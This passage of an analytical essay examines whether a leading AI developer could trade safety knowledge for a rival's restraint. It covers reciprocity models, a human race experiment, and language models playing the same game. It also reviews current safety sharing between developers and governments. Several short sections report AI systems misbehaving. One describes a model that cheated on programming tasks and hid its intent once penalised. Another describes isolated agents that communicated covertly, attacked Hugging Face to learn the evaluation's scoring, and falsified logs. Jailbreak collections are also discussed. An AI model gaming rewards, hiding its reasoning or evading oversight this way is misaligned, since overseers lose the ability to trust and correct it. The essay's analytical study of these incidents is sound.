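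In the small exchange above, a single refusal ends everything. Osgood wanted the first side to persist for a while without an answer, because he expected a suspicious opponent to dismiss the first gestures as a trick. That makes sense if the opponent is trustworthy but frightened. A hostile opponent, however, can collect several small gifts before the giver loses patience, so the early gifts need to be ones that would do the giver little harm if the opponent never returned them.

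In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded with conciliatory steps, and that August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's. The conditions were favourable, because both governments had just been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

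An exchange of arms reductions in 1991 comes closer to the case where cheating cannot be seen. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps about a week later. Neither side had a right to inspect the other. Reciprocation led both to make large reductions, but American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and outsiders could not settle the dispute without inspections.

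### The patient cheat

The 4.5% threshold depends on the cheat revealing itself in the small exchange, which a clever cheat would not do. If it holds back there, it gets 0.4 and then 1, a total of 1.4. If it cooperates and waits for the full exchange to cheat, it gets 0.3 and then 4, a total of 4.3. Waiting is better as long as the cheat thinks the chance of its partner cooperating in the full exchange is above one in thirty.

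If every cheat waits for the full exchange, a successful small exchange gives no evidence of whether the partner is trustworthy, and the threshold goes back to one half. Suppose 30 of every 100 possible partners are trustworthy and 70 are cheats. For a trustworthy party to do well by cooperating in the full exchange, at least 40 of the 70 cheats must have revealed themselves in the small one.

Raising the stakes more slowly can help, because it gives a cheat less to wait for. In one example, each exchange in a long series has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A very greedy cheat, which gets 10 instead of 4 from exploiting a partner, will do so immediately if each exchange is no more than about 55% larger than the one before. But a cheat that gets the original payoff of 4 will keep waiting unless the exchanges shrink by at least a third each time, which defeats the purpose of raising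 the stakes. Gradual sharing is therefore good at exposing greedy or impatient cheats, but not patient ones that also do fairly well from cooperating.

Raising the stakes gradually is difficult in an AI race because transformative AI would probably be worth far more than anything the lagging party could take earlier. The stakes would therefore jump at the end, however carefully the two sides had raised them until then.

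Strict enforcement also makes it harder to tell whether a partner is trustworthy. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which one state decides how strongly to reward cooperation and punish defection. Strong reciprocity gives hostile states good reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals little about their intentions. If the state reciprocates weakly, cooperation is better evidence of good intentions, but the state gives up the benefits of short-term cooperation with hostile states. A grim trigger is about as strong as reciprocity gets. If a laggard has kept a deal enforced this way for ten years, it has shown that keeping the deal was worthwhile, but an untrustworthy laggard would have found the same.

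Even if the laggard is only waiting for a better chance to cheat, the leader gets what it mainly wants, which is restraint, during the wait. Ten years without a forbidden programme are valuable even if the laggard's motives were bad. But it would be a mistake for the leader to treat those years as proof of good character and then hand over something the laggard could use to win.

### Showing what you have if the other side does too

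Suppose the leader and the laggard would each open their records if the other did, but neither wants to go first. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, no commitment by one side alone leads to mutual cooperation. If the leader commits to share no matter what the laggard does, the laggard does best to take the knowledge and cheat. In 2010, the economist Ehud Kalai and his colleagues proposed that each party commit to cooperate only if the other has committed to cooperate in return.

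*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies this idea to private information. The players are computer programs that can read each other. A program can commit to reveal what it knows if the other program is committed to suitable behaviour, such as revealing its own information and not exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such programs need no mediator to reach outcomes where neither side could do better without harming the other, even with hindsight about what each side knew.

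Each program's decision depends on a prediction of the other's, so the predictions could loop forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a way to avoid this. Each program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise runs a copy of the other program and does whatever the copy does. If that probability is 5%, the chain of copies ends after 20 runs on average. Two such programs cooperate with each other, and a program that always refuses gets almost nothing from them.

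Conditional disclosure would solve the unlucky leader's problem in the scheduled deal. The leader could commit to opening its research records whenever it missed a transfer, provided that the laggard's program was committed to opening its own records and not to race when it learned how small the gap had become. The laggard would then see that the leader had nothing left to share, and the deal could continue.

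This works only if three things can be checked. The program the other side reads must be the one that makes the decision. It must also control all the relevant information, because opening one set of records is useless if a second laboratory keeps another. And the records must be genuine. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. A government or a company has no source code to reveal. AI agents negotiating for two developers would have some, but a developer that could prove which program it was running, and what data that program could see, would already have solved a large part of the verification problem.

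Ordinary cryptography offers a weaker tool that works today. Every month, the leader could publish a digital fingerprint of its dated list of discoveries without revealing anything about the list. If it later published the list itself, anyone could confirm that the entries had not changed since. This would prove that the leader had made a particular discovery by a certain date, but not that it had made no others, which is the claim an unlucky leader has to defend.

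### How people played a simulated race

A bargain also depends on how real people respond to a rival's behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

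The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk.

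From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but that difference was not statistically significant in the main regressions. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

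The rival's last move was a better predictor. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In one version of it, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The regression the researchers had planned in advance gives weaker support, because its effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This regression gives each pair of players its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

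The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. In simpler versions that didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead.

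If people tend to copy their rivals, mistakes about a rival's behaviour could do a lot of harm. The players in this experiment saw every move correctly. If two players always copied what they thought the other did last, and each misread one move in a hundred, one error would set off a series of retaliations that only another error could stop. In the long run, each player would choose Unsafe half the time. The unlucky leader that misses a transfer could set off the same kind of retaliation. A player can end it by sometimes ignoring an apparent breach, though this also gives a cheat more opportunities.

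The experiment is weak evidence of how laboratories and states would behave. Its players risked a few pounds over about nine rounds, and they couldn't talk, share knowledge or hide anything. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, so nobody had the leader's selfish reason to make a rival safer. Because every race had the same competitive rules, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The findings about the rival's moves and the player's position came from analyses that the researchers chose after their original predictions failed, and the researchers warn against treating these findings as causal.

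### How language models played it

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, the models differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
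| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages can play differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records by the sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of the records fell into three cautious patterns.

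The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what people would do next, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, and it was about as useful for Claude Sonnet 5 (51%). For GPT-5-nano it had only 4% of the weight, while position in the race had 44%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival's moves followed the same rule, which made Claude Opus 5 seem to respond strongly to its rival when it was responding to the maximum risk.

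Pham and colleagues doubt that a plausible sequence of moves shows that a model understands the game. They tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. In a further test, its choices changed with the letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe, though the researchers treat this result with caution because the model had failed a check of its understanding. The study has no comparable audit of the seven models in the main comparison, so nobody knows how many of their choices came from similar confusion.

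Governments have good reason not to rely on language models to play a rival when rehearsing a bargain. The researchers tested models with *personas*, short descriptions of the company's executive added to the instructions. In the models tested with a full range of personas, going from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A rehearsal would therefore mostly reflect the government's own assumptions about how cautious its rival is.

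## What AI developers and governments share today

As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet offered a lagging AI developer a steady supply of knowledge in return for staying out of the race to build more capable AI. Leading developers mostly share warnings, test results and supervised access to their strongest systems, and they ask for little in return. Much of this sharing is between companies with similar capabilities, which can share most easily and probably need it least.

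### Sharing among the leaders

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the largest American developers support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share safety information about the most advanced AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members can share under their agreement. They can tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data, and about attempts to break into their systems. They can also warn that a model has become able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

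Sharing is voluntary, and the forum has published no rule that members must give as much as they receive, so the arrangement is closer to a trust-based exchange than to a bargain. Members can't easily tell what others are holding back, but they can check much of what they receive. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak from a rival can test it on its own model the same day.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. It doesn't say how many warnings they sent or faults they fixed. Because the forum is describing its own work, this is better evidence that competitors will use a system for sharing safety information than that the system prevents harm. In an issue brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called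 for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that legal worries still prevent some of it.

Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and every Chinese developer are outside the forum. The members have good reason to be careful about whom they add, because a collection of jailbreaks can also be used to misuse models. If, for example, each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 11% with six recipients and about 45% with thirty. The forum says it plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That first step would still leave out smaller developers, which may know the least about defending their models.

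The forum also helps its members stay ahead of less capable developers. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a marketing blog post that cites Bloomberg, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it in April to share ways of detecting *distillation* by Chinese companies. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. Sharing safety knowledge with some companies is compatible with protecting capabilities from others, but a Chinese developer that received a safety warning from the forum might reasonably wonder whether it was meant to improve safety or to protect the members' lead.

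OpenAI and Anthropic shared more openly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some safeguards so the other could test properly, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged the behavior of OpenAI's o3 to be at least as good as Claude's overall.

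This exchange needed unusually little trust because each company gave the other the same kind of access and could repeat the other's tests on its own models. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in the meantime, was better in several of the weak areas, though the company would presumably have worked on these anyway.

A laggard would find it hard to get the same deal. The leader would probably learn less from the laggard's tests than the laggard would learn from the leader's, and the leader would have to reveal how it looks for faults. The two companies also had a commercial reason to help each other, because if a well-known chatbot does something terrible, customers may lose faith in AI generally instead of switching to a competitor. That reason applies less to a distant laggard.

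### What anyone can read or use

Some of the most useful safety knowledge is public. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published an experiment on the danger of training on a model's chain of thought. Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

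Developers also give away tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with another to try to draw out deception or other bad behaviour, and a third model scores the results. Anyone can run it on their own model and read the transcripts, so a recipient can check the results without relying on Anthropic. The recipient still has to decide whether a worrying transcript reflects a real fault, and Anthropic won't know whether the recipient acts on that decision.

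Reports on accidents are another kind of public warning. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored participants, and less to steal the answers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

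A developer that has never seen anything like this can learn from it to test whether agents it believes are isolated really are, to keep its logs where the agents can't change them, and to monitor evaluations as closely as the products it sells. These steps don't make a model more capable, and a developer can take them without knowing how the agents got in, a detail that could help an attacker.

The reports are fairly credible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have denied that the attack had happened, but it could have said much less about its own failures. METR and Redwood Research gave readers a second view, although they depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence.

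Few weaker developers run a thousand agents at once, so most may not need these precautions yet. They can learn from a leader's accident before they face the same risk, which is an advantage if they remember the lesson by then. Readers of the reports didn't have to give anything in return, and nobody has published evidence of how many other developers changed their practices because of them.

### Helping defenders without giving away the model

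Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security holes to release to the public. In April 2026, it instead let a selected group use the model for defence under the name Project Glasswing. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and asked its partners to share what they learned.

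Anthropic let Google, a direct competitor, use its strongest model without revealing how it had built it. Google could look for security flaws in its own products, and Anthropic could see how Google used the model and cut off Google's access.

People and companies without access to the model also benefit. If the model finds a security hole in open-source software, the software's maintainers can check it and publish a fix. Everyone who installs the fix is safer, including Chinese companies that would never get access to the model. Unlike most of the warnings in the earlier sections, a report of a security hole is easy for a weaker party to check and hard to exaggerate.

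Someone still has to fix the security flaws a model finds. If a model found 50 serious flaws a week in a group of programs and volunteers could fix 20 a week, 300 would remain unfixed after ten weeks. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws. Restricting the model therefore gives defenders some time, and how much they gain depends on how many people they have to make the repairs.

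OpenAI has taken a similar approach. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, and Axios reported that the company would limit the full capability to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Since February it had also been offering stronger cyber tools to people who verified their identity and said they were doing defensive work.

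The companies choose recipients that they can identify, that they expect to behave well and that protect a lot of other people's software. These criteria are sensible for preventing misuse, but they favour large American companies over a provincial hospital or a small foreign developer, which may be less able to defend itself. Even if OpenAI invited a Chinese power company, it would still have to show its software to an American company.

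### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to build a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. It would share safety information with a less capable party, since China trails the United States in AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington later that week.

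ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

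Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements also don't specify what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the channel was still a concept in late September, and the main disagreement was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China didn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

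Huxiu also describes an incident that shows why the two governments might want such a channel. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that wrongly described the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story two days before Bessent made his proposal. Neither government has connected the two events, and Huxiu infers a link mainly from the dates.

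Governments can't warn each other about an incident until someone knows what happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have given China any useful information in the first week. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel.

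The receiving government also has to believe that an intrusion was an accident. A message is much more convincing if it arrives before that government has noticed the intrusion. Suppose the government initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a government whose companies had caused an accident would report it early 80% of the time, but one that had ordered an attack would do so only 5% of the time, because a report would help the victim end the attack. An early message then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 94%. Once the victim has discovered the intrusion, both kinds of sender will say it was an accident, so the message has little value as evidence.

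Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two countries would then share written methods as well as warnings, though probably not the methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

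Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the agreement, which does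 not involve sharing any knowledge.

The presidents' meeting was separate from the dialogue their officials had promised. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and neither government is known to have used the incident channel.

Both governments are trying to keep this cooperation separate from the AI race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent argued afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve the talks, but that a grand bargain was very unlikely. That fits the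 Goldilocks effect, since a country that feels safe in its lead has little reason to sacrifice anything for restraint.

### Letting outsiders watch from inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let evaluators from other organisations work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators get enough access, their work could partly replace the inspections that rivals won't allow each other to carry out.

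Evaluators could help a leading developer prove that a training method is dangerous without describing the method to rivals. An evaluator could read the developer's records, confirm the warning and say whether the developer had left out contrary results, which recipients could not learn from a published summary.

How much a rival should be reassured when an evaluator reports nothing depends on what the evaluator can see and whether it would report what it found. Say a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a dangerous project. If an evaluator had a 70% chance of finding and reporting such a project within a year, a year without a report should lower the rival's estimate to about 23%. If the rival thinks the evaluator would keep half of its discoveries to itself, the chance of a report drops to 35%, and the estimate should fall only to about 39%. A Chinese company might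 well think this of an American evaluator whose access depends on staying on good terms with the company it evaluates.

The details therefore matter, especially who chooses and pays the evaluators, which computers they may inspect, and whether they may publish without permission. The pledges also apply only to the leaders. An evaluator inside OpenAI can make OpenAI's warnings more believable, but it can't tell OpenAI whether a laggard is using OpenAI's advice or secretly racing. Trading knowledge for restraint would require a similar evaluator inside the laggard.

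### How far behind the followers are

All of these arrangements depend on the capability gap, and its size varies with how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The figures differ partly because the first includes American open models such as Meta's. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind.

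Huxiu uses a different measure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Huxiu describes this as a gap of 2.7%, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time.

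Users who compare models by voting on everyday answers may not notice a large difference in dangerous abilities. In April 2026, AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Most comparisons also leave out models that companies are keeping private, so the real gap may be wider than the public one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

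Even a reliable estimate of the gap in months wouldn't be enough to tell which kind of race the parties are in. In Stafford and Trager's main example, trading knowledge for restraint works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. The leader makes 0.4 discoveries per period, but the length of a period isn't specified. If a laggard is seven months behind and lacks everything the leader has discovered in that time, the number of discoveries it lacks depends on how long a period is assumed to be.

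| If one period lasts | Discoveries in seven months | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8, or about 3 | The leader stops sharing |
| 6 weeks | 1.9, or about 2 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 months | 0.9, or about 1 | The laggard races |

The same lag can therefore produce any of the three results, and nobody knows which row describes AI. In the model, all discoveries are also the same size, while real ones range from a small improvement in training to a new kind of system.

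The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. In May 2026, AISI estimated that the length of software task that the best models could reliably finish was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a developer seven months behind could manage tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it could manage tasks half as long. Gan's distinction between lag and catch-up time also implies that a developer seven months behind might need more or less than seven months to catch up.

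Less capable models can even be used more than the leading ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models, Chinese models were processing about three times as much text as American ones in September 2026, according to Huxiu. American models had accounted for 76% a year earlier. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. But a weaker model can cause many accidents if it is widely used, so its developer may be a more important recipient of safety knowledge than the model's capability ranking suggests.

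### Whether weaker developers use what others share

Weaker developers adopt published safety methods, at least when these also improve their products. In 2022, Anthropic published *constitutional AI*, a method in which a model criticises and judges answers using a written list of principles, so that people don't have to judge each one. It was meant to make models harmless as well as helpful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its 2024 technical report on its V3 model that it had used this approach for questions without a single right answer. The benefit it reported was a much better score in subjective evaluations. For its R1 model, DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to make answers more helpful and less harmful.

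A developer that uses a method may not use it well. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The department has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but DeepSeek had published the model, so others could repeat the test.

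The result is more than a year old, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek did so much worse. The company's engineers may not have known how to make the model resist jailbreaks, or they may have known but preferred to spend their time on performance. Sharing methods would help in the first case but do little in the second. The test does show that, without inspectors or an agreement, a leader can learn a lot about how a laggard's openly released models behave, though not what else the laggard is building.

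Written commitments have spread less evenly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In March 2025, METR compared the published frameworks of 12 companies, none of them Chinese. Several leading companies have put their frameworks online, where others can easily borrow from them, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

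Nobody appears to have studied weaker developers before and after they received safety knowledge, or compared them with similar developers that did not receive it. Without such a study, it is hard to tell whether a developer adopted a shared method or discovered it independently. DeepSeek named the source of its method, but most companies publish much less about their training.

The warning about chains of thought suggests that developers can fail to follow safety advice even when they are willing to. OpenAI researchers had published the warning about a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models affected by the mistake. Both companies understood the danger and wanted to avoid it. A less capable developer would probably benefit more from the warning if it came with software that checks every training run for the mistake.
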